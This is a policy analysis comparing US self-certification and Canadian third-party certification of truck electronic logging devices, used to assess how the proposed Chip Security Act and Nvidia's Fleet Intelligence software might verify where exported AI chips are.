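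Electronic logging devices (ELDs) replaced paper logs, which drivers falsified so often that people called them "comic books", according to Lockridge (2026) in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*. The United States and Canada now require nearly the same device, but the United States has makers certify their own devices, while Canada requires an independent body to certify them.

### The US rule and the maker's declaration

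The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, published the US rule in December 2015. *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) sets minimum performance and design standards. Its technical appendix specifies what a device must record and how it must send the data to an inspector, but lets makers choose the hardware and write the software. The appendix is much more detailed than CALEA's list of four capabilities, so makers have less room to misunderstand what the government wants.

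The checking is much looser. Under FMCSA's *ELD Registration and Certification*, a provider registers on the agency's website and certifies each model and version it sells. Trucking companies may use only devices on the resulting public list. Providers must state how they tested the device, but they do not have to follow FMCSA's published test procedures. The agency says it would use its own procedures in any independent evaluation. A listing therefore shows that the maker has certified the device, but FMCSA may never have tested it.

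FMCSA can later remove a device, but it must first write to the provider with its reasons and any corrective action it wants, partly to protect the provider's interest in the product. Much of the burden of a removal falls on customers. They have 60 days to replace a revoked device, and after that an inspector may order a driver still using it off the road, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026).

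### How drivers and providers cheat

Drivers can cheat even when the device has no flaw. A driver who has used up his hours can log in as a co-driver who is not in the truck, or borrow someone else's account. The device then accurately records the truck's movements under the wrong name.

Other cheating needs the provider's help. On November 12, 2026, FMCSA took 133 devices off its list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121 of them, and providers withdrew the other 12. According to Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, the agency said some providers ran a support line that trucking companies could call to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was on the road. It also said that some uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections, and that others produced logs showing trucks travelling at up to 130 mph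 so that trips appeared to use fewer of the driver's hours.

Self-certification cannot stop a provider like this, because the company signing the declaration is the one selling the fraud. A more precise specification would not help either, since these providers presumably knew that a log should not show a truck as parked and moving at the same time.

The number of removals is weaker evidence of how common such fraud is. The stated reason for the 121 revocations was that providers had failed to meet federal requirements, which could cover anything from organized cheating to a badly formatted data file. Counts for earlier years also disagree. Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) reported hundreds of devices on the revoked list, 62 of them new that year, while Truckers News' *FMCSA creates new review process for electronic logging devices* (2025) put the year's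 removals at about 23. Revocations sped up late in the year, with 14 between mid-October and early December, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025). That could mean the devices were getting worse or the agency was looking harder.

Evidence on the effects of tampering is also mixed. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) reported an analysis by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an inspectors' organization, which found that fleets cited for tampering have a 56 percent higher crash rate. But a company that falsifies logs probably also skimps on maintenance and training, so tampering may not have caused all the extra crashes.

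ELDs seem to have helped overall. Transport Canada's *Questions and Answers on Electronic Logging Devices (ELDs)* cites US figures of a 50 percent fall in violations of the hours rules and an 11.7 percent fall in crash rates among companies using ELDs. The first figure is weak evidence, because a successfully falsified log also shows no violation. The fall in crashes is more persuasive, although companies that used ELDs may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

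### Shared software and weak security

In 2024, independent researchers at Colorado State University showed that an attacker could take over a common type of ELD through its wireless connection, and warned that malicious software could spread from one truck to another. An ELD must connect to the engine computer to work, so the government mandate gave attackers a possible way into that computer in most long-haul trucks. An ELD, like the intercept function in a telephone switch, can satisfy inspectors who read its output and still be dangerous.

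The public list may also make the market look more varied than it is. *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a trade group, believe dozens of registered devices may run on the same software platforms. If they are right, FMCSA can revoke one device while the same flaw remains in devices sold under other brand names. Leaving the design to makers may therefore not have produced many independent designs. Shared software would also make a failure rate hard to calculate, because the number of listings would not match the number of distinct products.

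### The new vetting of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of its vetting of logging devices. According to the trucking news site CDLLife, the agency now first verifies the provider's contact information and the device's technical specifications and images. It then checks the application against its lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices, and approves it, denies it or asks for more information. The California Trucking Association told its members that the old system had made it easier to re-register revoked devices, which led to repeated revocations and replacement bills.

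Checking for revoked devices is an easy and obvious improvement. But every step CDLLife listed deals with documents and pictures, so a provider with a clean record could pass all of them while running a support line that erases driving time. Lockridge (2025) noted in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* that the agency had not gone as far as requiring third-party certification.

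The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) listed the new vetting among the department's achievements that February. FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes 10 ELDs and gives carriers 60 days to replace devices* (2026) reported ten more removals in July, before the 133 in November. These removals show how many unacceptable devices self-certification had let through, but not that the new vetting failed, since some or all of the devices may have joined the list before it began.

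Four days after the November removals, the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents trucking companies, published a plan to replace self-certification with independent certification, as in Canada. Lockridge reported that ATA thinks FMCSA could carry out three of the plan's six recommendations fairly quickly without new regulations. The inspectors' alliance had also called for third-party certification, according to Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification*. Honest trucking companies have reason to want stricter testing, even of equipment that restricts them, because they compete with companies that cheat and pay for a new device when their provider loses its listing. Telephone carriers had a similar reason to want the government to test wiretap software.

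### Canada's outside certifiers

Canada published its mandate in June 2019. Its technical standard is closely aligned with the US one, according to Transport Canada, the federal transport department. The main difference is that before sale, a maker must pay a government-accredited certification body of its choice to test the device under official procedures. Once the device passes, the maker must embed the certificate number in its software and tell the certifier about any later change. CALEA had no such rule for wiretap software, and some carriers' taps stopped working after upgrades.

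| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The maker | An accredited body that the maker chooses and pays |
| Official test procedures | Optional | Required |
| Changes after certification | The maker certifies the new version | The maker informs the certifier, which decides what to do |
| Devices | 133 removed in November 2026 alone | 106 certified in spring 2026 |
| Who enforces the rule on the road | Inspectors, using the federal list | Provinces and territories, using the federal list |

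Outside testing took time to set up. Canada's mandate took effect in June 2021, before any device had been certified. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that officials put off enforcement until January 2023, partly for that reason and partly because fleets and provinces needed time. The testing itself takes four to six weeks, according to FPInnovations, one of the certifiers. FPInnovations also offers to evaluate white-label products, which one company makes and another sells under its own name, so it should at least know when two devices it certifies are the same.

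Most of the revocations that make Canada's record look no better than the American one seem to be administrative. Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* had 106 certified entries and 55 revoked ones in spring 2026. CSA Group, one of the original three certifiers, left the business in 2023, and its customers had to move to one of the others. Park (2024), in *Is Your ELD on Transport Canada's 'No Longer Certified' List?*, explained that the new certifier reviewed each device and issued a new certificate, and the old one then appeared as revoked. Of the first 25 revoked entries in the spring list, 15 have only certificate numbers from CSA's series, and the companies behind all 15 also had certified devices. A version of the list from early 2026, which left out most of these reissues, had 101 certified devices and 16 revoked ones. Transport Canada gave no reasons for those 16,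 and some companies may have stopped selling the product.

### A certified device that allegedly allowed false logs

An early case in Canada raised doubts about third-party certification. In September 2021 Gary Dhaliwal, whose company Hutch Systems had the first certified ELD in the country, complained to Transport Canada about a competitor's device, the Guardian ELOG. FreightWaves' *Canada ELD tester investigated as video claims device can be cheated* describes a video in which he connected the device to a car, manually set it to "driving", drove, and then changed 17 minutes of driving into rest. The Canadian standard prohibits devices from letting anyone shorten automatically recorded driving time.

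Dhaliwal was a competitor, and he had adapted a truck device to fit a passenger car, so his video is not strong proof that the Guardian was defective. The Guardian's maker, Diesel Tech Industries, said that the manual setting had made the record a manual entry, which drivers may edit. But it also said that the official test procedure did not cover this scenario, and suggested adding it. FreightWaves obtained the procedure and found nothing that clearly matched the scenario. Dhaliwal, who admitted falsifying logs as a young driver, called it "an obvious test". As with Clipper, a tester who followed only the official requirements could miss what a user would try first.

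Dhaliwal's main complaint was that the certifier, COMDriver Tech, let makers perform most of the tests themselves and then verified and audited the results. The international standard for certification bodies allows this, but he called it "worse than even self-certification" because it gave people a false sense of security. That is an exaggeration, since an audited test is harder to fake than an unaudited one. But the arrangement was closer to self-certification than the phrase "third-party" suggests. FPInnovations, by contrast, had tested so thoroughly that some makers complained the testing was excessive.

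Transport Canada opened an inquiry, according to FreightWaves' sources. COMDriver is still one of the two accredited certifiers, and the Guardian was still on the certified list in 2026. Judging by certificate numbers on the early 2026 list, COMDriver had certified devices from 27 companies and FPInnovations from 14. Makers could just as easily have chosen COMDriver for its price or speed as for an easier test. But when makers choose and pay their certifier, one that finds too many faults risks losing customers, and the government has to watch the certifiers as well as the devices. Transport Canada said it checked a sample of the certifiers' work each year.

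### How much of the difference comes from certification

The United States and Canada make an unusually good comparison because their devices have nearly the same function and technical standard but different certifiers. However, the US trucking market is also much larger, which gives a fraudulent provider more potential customers. Provinces enforce the Canadian rule, and they may look for tampering less often or less well than the Americans do. A short list of revoked devices could therefore result from either good certification or weak enforcement. Transport Canada said it had no Canadian data on whether the devices reduce fatigue.

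Canadian certification probably works mainly by keeping some companies out of the market. If registering only means filling in a form, it is much cheaper for a provider to sell falsified logs until FMCSA catches it and then return under a new name. Weeks of paid testing for each new name would make that less profitable. Established companies such as Samsara, Motive and Geotab sell in both countries, so self-certification does not seem to have stopped them from making devices that can pass an outside test.

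Certification is much less useful against log tampering through a provider's support line. A laboratory tests the device the provider submits, but the provider's staff can later alter the logs on their own servers. A dishonest provider would not report that as a change to its product. Testing the device also cannot stop drivers from sharing a login. Transport Canada acknowledges that problem, and fines drivers $1,000 and companies $2,000 for tampering.

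To catch those frauds, someone has to compare the log with the truck. An inspector can stop the vehicle, see that there is only one person in the cab, and check the log against fuel receipts and delivery papers. Even a log that the provider has falsified must match the distance the truck has covered, so some falsified logs showed trucks doing 130 mph. If the device is no longer on the list, the inspector can take the driver off the road.

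Exported AI chips usually undergo nothing like a roadside inspection. A chip may sit for years in a foreign data centre that US officials seldom or never visit, and its location report may be the only evidence of where it is. If BIS found a location feature defective, it could refuse further licences, but it could not stop and check the chips already abroad the way inspectors can with trucks.

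## The Chip Security Act: which design choices it leaves to chipmakers

The Chip Security Act is a US bill to detect AI chips that smugglers divert to China and other forbidden destinations after export. Its first version was written on the assumption that the chip itself would help report its location. Later versions also allow a visit from an auditor or a signed statement from the company that runs the data centre. Under the June 2026 text, the Secretary of Commerce, who is in charge of BIS, chooses among these methods, rather than Congress or chipmakers.

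### From location checks to a menu of methods

The May 2025 bill gave the Secretary 180 days to require that every exported chip come "outfitted with" chip security mechanisms that "implement location verification". A chip security mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so even this version did not specify a technology. But "outfitted" implied that the mechanism had to be in the chip or attached to it, and it had to establish the chip's location.

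A draft of July 15, 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", allowed a year, and gave examples of acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by an American company or its subsidiary that it can account for all its chips and keeps them under secure control;
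- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server judges a chip's distance from how quickly it answers a signal;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can verify a chip's location "with significant confidence".

The first two methods depended on the change of wording, because a chip can't be outfitted with an auditor. The original bill also required Commerce to study workload verification, which checks what kind of computing a chip is doing, and ways to alter how illicitly acquired chips work. Neither topic appears in the June 2026 text.

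In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version by 42 votes to 0. By then the required result had changed too. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central clause, under which a mechanism must "to the maximum extent practicable" enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The June text defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country the Secretary names. This is easier to achieve than the original result. A chip licensed for Malaysia that turned up in Thailand would be in the wrong place, but it would not have reached a destination of concern unless the Secretary had named Thailand.

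Three months later, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the measure to the annual defense bill. It replaced "to the maximum extent practicable" with "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that the Secretary must first send to Congress. Exporters and critics can argue about what is practicable, but under the June wording the Secretary's own report sets the limit. If the Secretary recommended little, the rule would require little.

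| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Time to impose the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Methods listed | None | Audits, company certifications, pings, others | Audits, company attestations, pings, others and combinations |
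| Duty to report diversion or tampering | Commerce must impose it | Commerce must impose it | Commerce may impose a reporting duty |
| Better mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Same | Commerce may require them |

The June text covers chips and computers for data centres. It leaves out central processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States, and it puts no duty on a factory that makes chips to another company's design.

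Commerce would have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 and finish them within a year. That allows 60 days to turn the report into draft rules and 95 more to deal with comments. The first rules could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Commerce could not require a better technique invented after that day until the second stage, which starts with an assessment of possible enhancements two years after enactment.

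### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's defense bill would include the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Beijing objected within days, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

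Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on December 3. The next day Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congressional leaders had agreed to include all three measures in the combined defense bill but had not yet released it. Bloomberg expected the release as soon as that week. The bill's wording may differ from the June amendment, but Faisal's summary, that Commerce would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", suggests that at least some of the amendment's options survived the negotiations.

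Scott gave his approval shortly before a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his opening statement, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not catch those developers, because the chips they use have not moved.

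### The June 2026 text beside CALEA

| | CALEA | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Required result | Four wiretap capabilities | "Reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip |
| Who chooses the method | Carriers, usually through an industry standard | The Secretary, who may vary it by region and by party |
| Safe harbor | Yes, for a published industry standard | None |
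| How outsiders can intervene | Anyone may petition the FCC, and courts can review its order | Public consultation, with most judicial review excluded |
| Limit on official designs | Police have no authority under the Act to require a specific design or prohibit a feature | Congress does not direct the Secretary to require certain features |
| Later changes | The FCC, by rule | The Secretary may require enhanced mechanisms |
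| Exemptions | Extensions of time from the FCC | A waiver by the Secretary, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Outside testing before sale | None required | None required |

Both laws require a result without quantifying it. Commerce could set numbers, such as the share of diverted chips that a mechanism must detect and how soon. Without such numbers, a yearly inventory and an hourly signal could both pass as "reliable".

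The menu of mechanisms gives chipmakers much less choice than it appears to, because the Secretary "may require chip security mechanisms that vary by geographical region and by party". Commerce could accept a signed statement from an American cloud company but demand pings from a reseller in Southeast Asia. The FBI never had a comparable power over carriers. The June text would also let Commerce take a lighter approach and accept any mechanism that meets a stated level of performance. If Commerce picked a method, chipmakers would still decide how to engineer it, unless the rule specified that too.

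The Act gives outsiders less influence than they had under CALEA. Commerce must hold "robust" consultations with companies, academics and experts in security and privacy. But the June text also adopts the 2018 export control law's confidentiality rule and its exclusion of most judicial review. A university laboratory could therefore comment on the draft rule but could not easily find out how a particular company had complied, or sue if Commerce ignored its comments.

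The June text improves on CALEA by letting officials find out more for themselves. Commerce may verify a chip's ownership and location in whatever way it considers appropriate, keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and make designers and sellers supply the information for that record, including essential details of their chip security mechanisms. The final rule may also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it may lawfully be, once they have had reasonable time to repair it, so a missing confirmation would serve as a warning. The FBI wanted a similar warning from the continuity tone, which the FCC refused to require. Commerce does not have to use any of these powers, however, and it would still need a foreign data centre's cooperation to look inside.

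Commerce's assessment, due after two years, must also estimate what it would cost, at scale, to tamper with chips or otherwise get around the methods it examines. The estimate is sensible, but it comes a year after the first mechanisms go into service. It can also miss the cheapest attack, as NIST's figure for reverse-engineering the Clipper chip did.

### What Congress does not direct

The June text includes rules of construction that resemble the design bar. Nothing in the measure, they provide, "may be construed to direct the Secretary to":

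- require a mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do, such as a kill switch, which disables it remotely, or geofencing, which stops it from working outside a set area;
- require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" the chip's cybersecurity;
- mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

The July 2025 draft had similar rules, but it did not contain the word "meaningfully" and it referred to any "hardware-based" location check. The phrase that replaced "hardware-based" clearly leaves room for checks that use security circuits already in the chip.

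CALEA's design bar denies police the authority to dictate equipment designs. The June text of the Chip Security Act provides only that Congress is not ordering the Secretary to require a kill switch, so the Secretary may still be free to require one.

If Commerce found in 2029 that smugglers could easily fool software checks, it might want to require a tamper-resistant location circuit in every exported chip. The June text lets the Secretary require products to incorporate enhanced mechanisms, and its definition of a chip security mechanism includes hardware. The rules of construction don't clearly take that power away. In August 2025, a senior official had already mentioned discussion of possible "software or physical changes" to chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

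The literal reading, under which the clause does not forbid such requirements, is probably the better one. A chipmaker would argue that Congress must have meant to forbid them, since otherwise the clause does nothing, and Judge Orenstein reasoned similarly in Apple's favour. But even read literally, the clause would counter any claim that the duty to ensure "reliable verification" obliges the Secretary to order kill switches. The drafters also used "shall", "may" and "authorized" elsewhere in the same text, so they had the vocabulary for a prohibition. With so little judicial review, a court might never have to decide the question.

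Another rule of construction preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws, so the Secretary can presumably still act through licence conditions. The June text names the Secretary, which avoids any dispute over whether BIS counts as a law enforcement agency. But it has no counterpart to the second half of CALEA's design bar, which covers prohibitions on features.

The looser wording lets Commerce require a proven hardware design if software fails, which a true design bar would prevent. But it also means a chipmaker may be wrong to treat the list of excluded features as a promise. Whether the wording is a fault depends on which of these concerns matters more.

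### The case for naming no technology

Chips and smuggling methods change faster than statutes. If Congress wrote pings into law and smugglers learned to defeat them a year later, Congress would have to pass a new Act before Commerce could require anything else. As with Clipper, a single design would also spread any flaw to every unit. A flexible law lets Commerce use different methods in different places. The June text requires Commerce to work out how the rules apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad, where an audit might be easier to arrange than regular location reports.

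Supporters also argue that the simplest technical method needs no new hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that modern AI chips already support remote attestation and that cloud companies use it, and argues that a software update could add a location check. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Representative Bill Foster that much of the necessary technology is already in Nvidia's chips.

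This makes a mandate cheaper, but it doesn't ensure that Commerce will choose the technical method. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal, but the June text doesn't require tags. Commerce could comply with the law by accepting inventories from everyone, without any chip reporting its location.

### Standards first, and what Nvidia said in private

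In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the technology lobby TechNet and other groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a comprehensive review of technical feasibility and standardization before any legislation. They warned that the bill might cost too much and still fail to meet its goals. NIST, the government's standards agency, would be the natural body to run such a review.

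This position is self-interested, but experience with CALEA gives it weight. The lack of a settled standard delayed wiretap equipment, and a public standard let researchers find a weakness. A published standard for location checks would give testers something to test and save smaller chipmakers from inventing their own. The June timetable may leave Commerce little choice but to accept whatever the largest companies have already built.

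A review with no end date is also an effective way to stop a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the demand for further study a delay tactic. J-STD-025 took more than seven years to settle, even with a mandate already in force. A NIST standard doesn't guarantee a sound design either, since NIST published the standard for Clipper. The June amendment already grants part of what the trade groups want. Commerce must assess feasibility and cost before it writes the rules, but it has 210 days to do so.

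In March 2026, SIA, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Foster, who co-sponsored the bill in 2025, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately taken the opposite view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays his account that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put it in writing.

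Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Both statements could also be sincere, since Nvidia may be able to build a location check that a smaller company could not, and a check can work on an honest customer's chips without catching a smuggler. Still, Foster's account is plausible. By the time SIA wrote, Nvidia had already announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that could indicate which country a customer's chips were in. Lawmakers had to judge feasibility largely from what the companies chose to tell them, and the companies had reason to say different things in public and in private.

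### The security objection

Nvidia has made the broadest argument against mandated features. It says good security depends on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can compromise or shut down a system. It also cites the Clipper chip as proof that built-in backdoors fail.

The flaw that Blaze found in Clipper is better evidence that customers could fool a location check than that hackers could use one to break in. The truck logging devices that researchers took over are a closer comparison for the danger of a break-in. Supporters say a software-based location check adds no new hardware vulnerability. Even if that is true, the update and the servers it connects to could have vulnerabilities.

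The proposed record of exported chips would itself be a security risk. A foreign intelligence service that broke into it could learn where America's customers keep their most valuable computers and who uses them. Salt Typhoon stole data connected with wiretap orders, which shows why foreign spies would want such a list.

The menu of options addresses some of these concerns. An audit adds no code to a chip, and a feature that only reports location does less damage in the wrong hands than one that can shut the chip down. But foreign customers may not care about these differences. Transformer describes the fear that buyers abroad will see American chips as surveillance equipment and switch to other suppliers. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia's representatives over location tracking and other alleged security risks in its H20 chip, according to Bloomberg.

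The June text includes a waiver to address lost sales. To grant it, the Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would first have to receive a "detailed quantitative analysis". These conditions may be hard to meet before companies lose their customers.

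### Foster's licences to operate a chip

Foster would go much further than the bill he co-sponsored. Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters before the bill's introduction that he wanted regulators to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, described combining expiring licences with circuits that could prove a chip's location by answering cryptographic challenges from trusted modules. In November 2026 he said that in the new year he would propose requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, and that the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

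A stolen chip would stop working if it needed a fresh licence every few months, unless the smuggler could defeat the licensing system. Under the Chip Security Act, BIS learns from a successful check that a chip is missing, by which time a Chinese laboratory may be training models on it. BIS can then punish the exporter or refuse further export licences, but the chip keeps working. Periodic licensing would also make it matter less that a missing signal is hard to interpret, because a chip that sent no signal could not renew its licence.

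The drawback is that every honest customer would depend on the same system. A failed server or a stolen signing key could stop data centres around the world, and foreign governments would have to trust Washington not to withhold renewals in a dispute. Foster's plan would also leave less of the design to chipmakers. The owner of a smuggled chip can take it apart in private, so the licence check would probably need protected hardware, and BIS could hardly accept a chipmaker's word that the check worked. An expiring licence comes very close to a kill switch, which the rules of construction specifically list as something Congress is not ordering.

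### Which method would become the norm

If Commerce let exporters choose, they would presumably compare the cost and trouble of each method first.

| Method | Who does most of the work | Change to the chip | How a dishonest operator might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Auditor and data centre | None | Borrow chips for the day of the visit |
| Company attestation | Data centre operator | None | Sign a false statement |
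| Ping-based check | Chipmaker, and whoever runs the servers | Software or firmware | Interfere with the chip's answers |

Attestation looks easiest for an American cloud company with data centres abroad, because it already controls its chips and counts them for its own accounts. Under the June text, the Secretary must determine that the company certifies continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. This is still close to self-certification, since the company that holds the chips also signs the statement and no outsider has to count them. The risk seems tolerable for a large company with much to lose, but less so for some others the text would admit. The July 2025 draft accepted statements only from American companies and their subsidiaries. The June text adds any entity that the Secretary considers reliable, but its conditions about secure control mention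 only the American ones.

Other operators might find an audit easiest. The June text does not specify who conducts it, how often, or with how much notice. With one audit a year, a chip stolen at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that operators with notice could move incriminating objects off the site. An operator whose chips had been smuggled away would more likely bring in borrowed chips to fill the empty racks. Unannounced visits and serial number checks would make that harder, and Commerce could require both.

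The Chip Security Act makes it awkward for Commerce to refuse the easy methods, because it lists audits, attestations and pings as chip security mechanisms. Only methods that fall under the catch-all option must provide "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. The listed methods must still enable "reliable verification", so Commerce could reject a weak version, but it would have to explain why a method Congress listed was not good enough.

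The cases so far suggest that companies take the convenient route when a rule allows it. Telephone carriers did so with delivery interfaces, and some makers of logging devices may have done so when they chose a Canadian certifier.

For chips, software may prove the convenient way to comply, because Nvidia, the largest seller, already has some. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its neocloud customers (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Faisal. That would give BIS more frequent information than a yearly visit. It could also make Nvidia's tool the de facto standard before Commerce has written a rule, and the June text would not require anyone outside Nvidia to test it first.

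## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and location checks by signal delay

Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. Nvidia offers it free to data centres that want to know which chips are overheating, idle or about to fail. No law required it, and Nvidia chose the design itself. The company now also presents it as a way to combat smuggling, which is much harder because some of the people running the software may want it to fail.

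### What runs on the customer's server

The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server that holds Nvidia chips. The agent sends readings over the internet to a service on Nvidia's computers. According to Nvidia, the agent only reads data and never changes the server's settings.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent sends about each machine, including the chips' serial numbers, their driver and firmware versions, and the server's private and public IP addresses. The agent also regularly reports temperature, power, memory use and errors, and how busy the chip's AI circuits are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location check would be less intrusive than the data Nvidia already collects, since power use alone could reveal when a customer is training a model. That seems right, at least for a check that reports only a rough position.

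The public IP address is the best clue to location on the list, but it is weak because it shows roughly where a server's traffic enters the internet, and companies often route traffic through another city or country. The list has no coordinates or round-trip times, though it predates the November requirement and Nvidia may have added to it.

Operators can also sort their servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes as groups of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre or a country. According to Nvidia's *Usage* instructions, the operator can enter the zone when enrolling a server, so the zone shows only where the operator says the server is.

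Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's source code under a licence that lets anyone read and change it, so customers can check that the agent does not send their models or data to Nvidia. The code does not show how Nvidia's service interprets what it receives.

Unlike the customer, BIS needs to know that nobody has made the agent send false information. Open code cannot guarantee that, because the operator controls the server. Operators can also limit what Nvidia learns without altering the code. Nvidia's *Configuration* page explains how to lengthen the reporting interval, leave out machine information or turn off the integrity check. These options are reasonable in a maintenance tool, but a compliance tool would need to restrict them, or at least flag their use. Nvidia took a small step in that direction with version 1.6, when the agent began reporting how often it runs its health checks,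 according to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes.

### What attestation adds

The integrity check uses remote attestation, which is much harder to fake because the signature comes from the chip. The agent requests measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration. The chip signs them, using certificates that trace back to Nvidia, and the agent forwards them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. By default, the check runs once a day.

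Passing the check is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip with unmodified firmware produced the answer. It does not show where the chip is, since a chip in Shenzhen could sign the same measurements as one in Singapore. The signature also does not authenticate the IP address and other details that the agent collects from the server.

Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer generations of chips. Hopper chips, which include the widely used H100, can run the agent without attestation, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide. For those chips, Nvidia has to rely on reports from software the operator controls.

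An independent check of an Nvidia chip is also hard to get. Intel runs its own attestation service, Trust Authority, which verifies Intel's protected computing environments. When a customer asks it to check an Nvidia chip as well, it forwards the evidence to Nvidia's service and returns the result. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel cannot complete the check.

### Who sees the results

Customers see their own machines on a dashboard, and cloud companies can receive alerts about servers their tenants use. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, so an auditor who arrives after two years might find half the record gone.

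The customer can download an inventory report, signed by Nvidia, to show to outsiders. Nvidia's *Reports* page explains how anyone can use a free program to confirm that Nvidia produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. This is an improvement on a spreadsheet from the customer, but the customer still chooses which period and which groups of machines the report covers. A company that had lost 1,000 of its 5,000 chips could hand over a genuine report on the other 4,000.

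An auditor could catch this by comparing serial numbers with the exporter's records, if the serial numbers are right. In version 1.3, Nvidia fixed a bug that produced duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 chips. The bug was probably an ordinary software fault, but it shows why an auditor should sometimes also inspect the chips themselves.

Nvidia does not record its signatures in a public log, and says this does not weaken the check. That is true for detecting an altered file, but a log would also help an auditor find out whether Nvidia had signed other reports on the same fleet.

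*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records are also used in BIS audits. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data outside those audits.

### From option to requirement

When Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it called the tool optional and said its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with the tool to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia's wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States followed on November 30, the day before three days of congressional hearings began.

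Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Fleet Intelligence already monitored more than 100,000 data centre chips, by Nvidia's count. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that products were in permitted locations, so it evidently does not think the software can replace inspections.

The figure of 100,000 is hard to interpret. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia gave no total for comparison and that no outsider had checked the number. For scale, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

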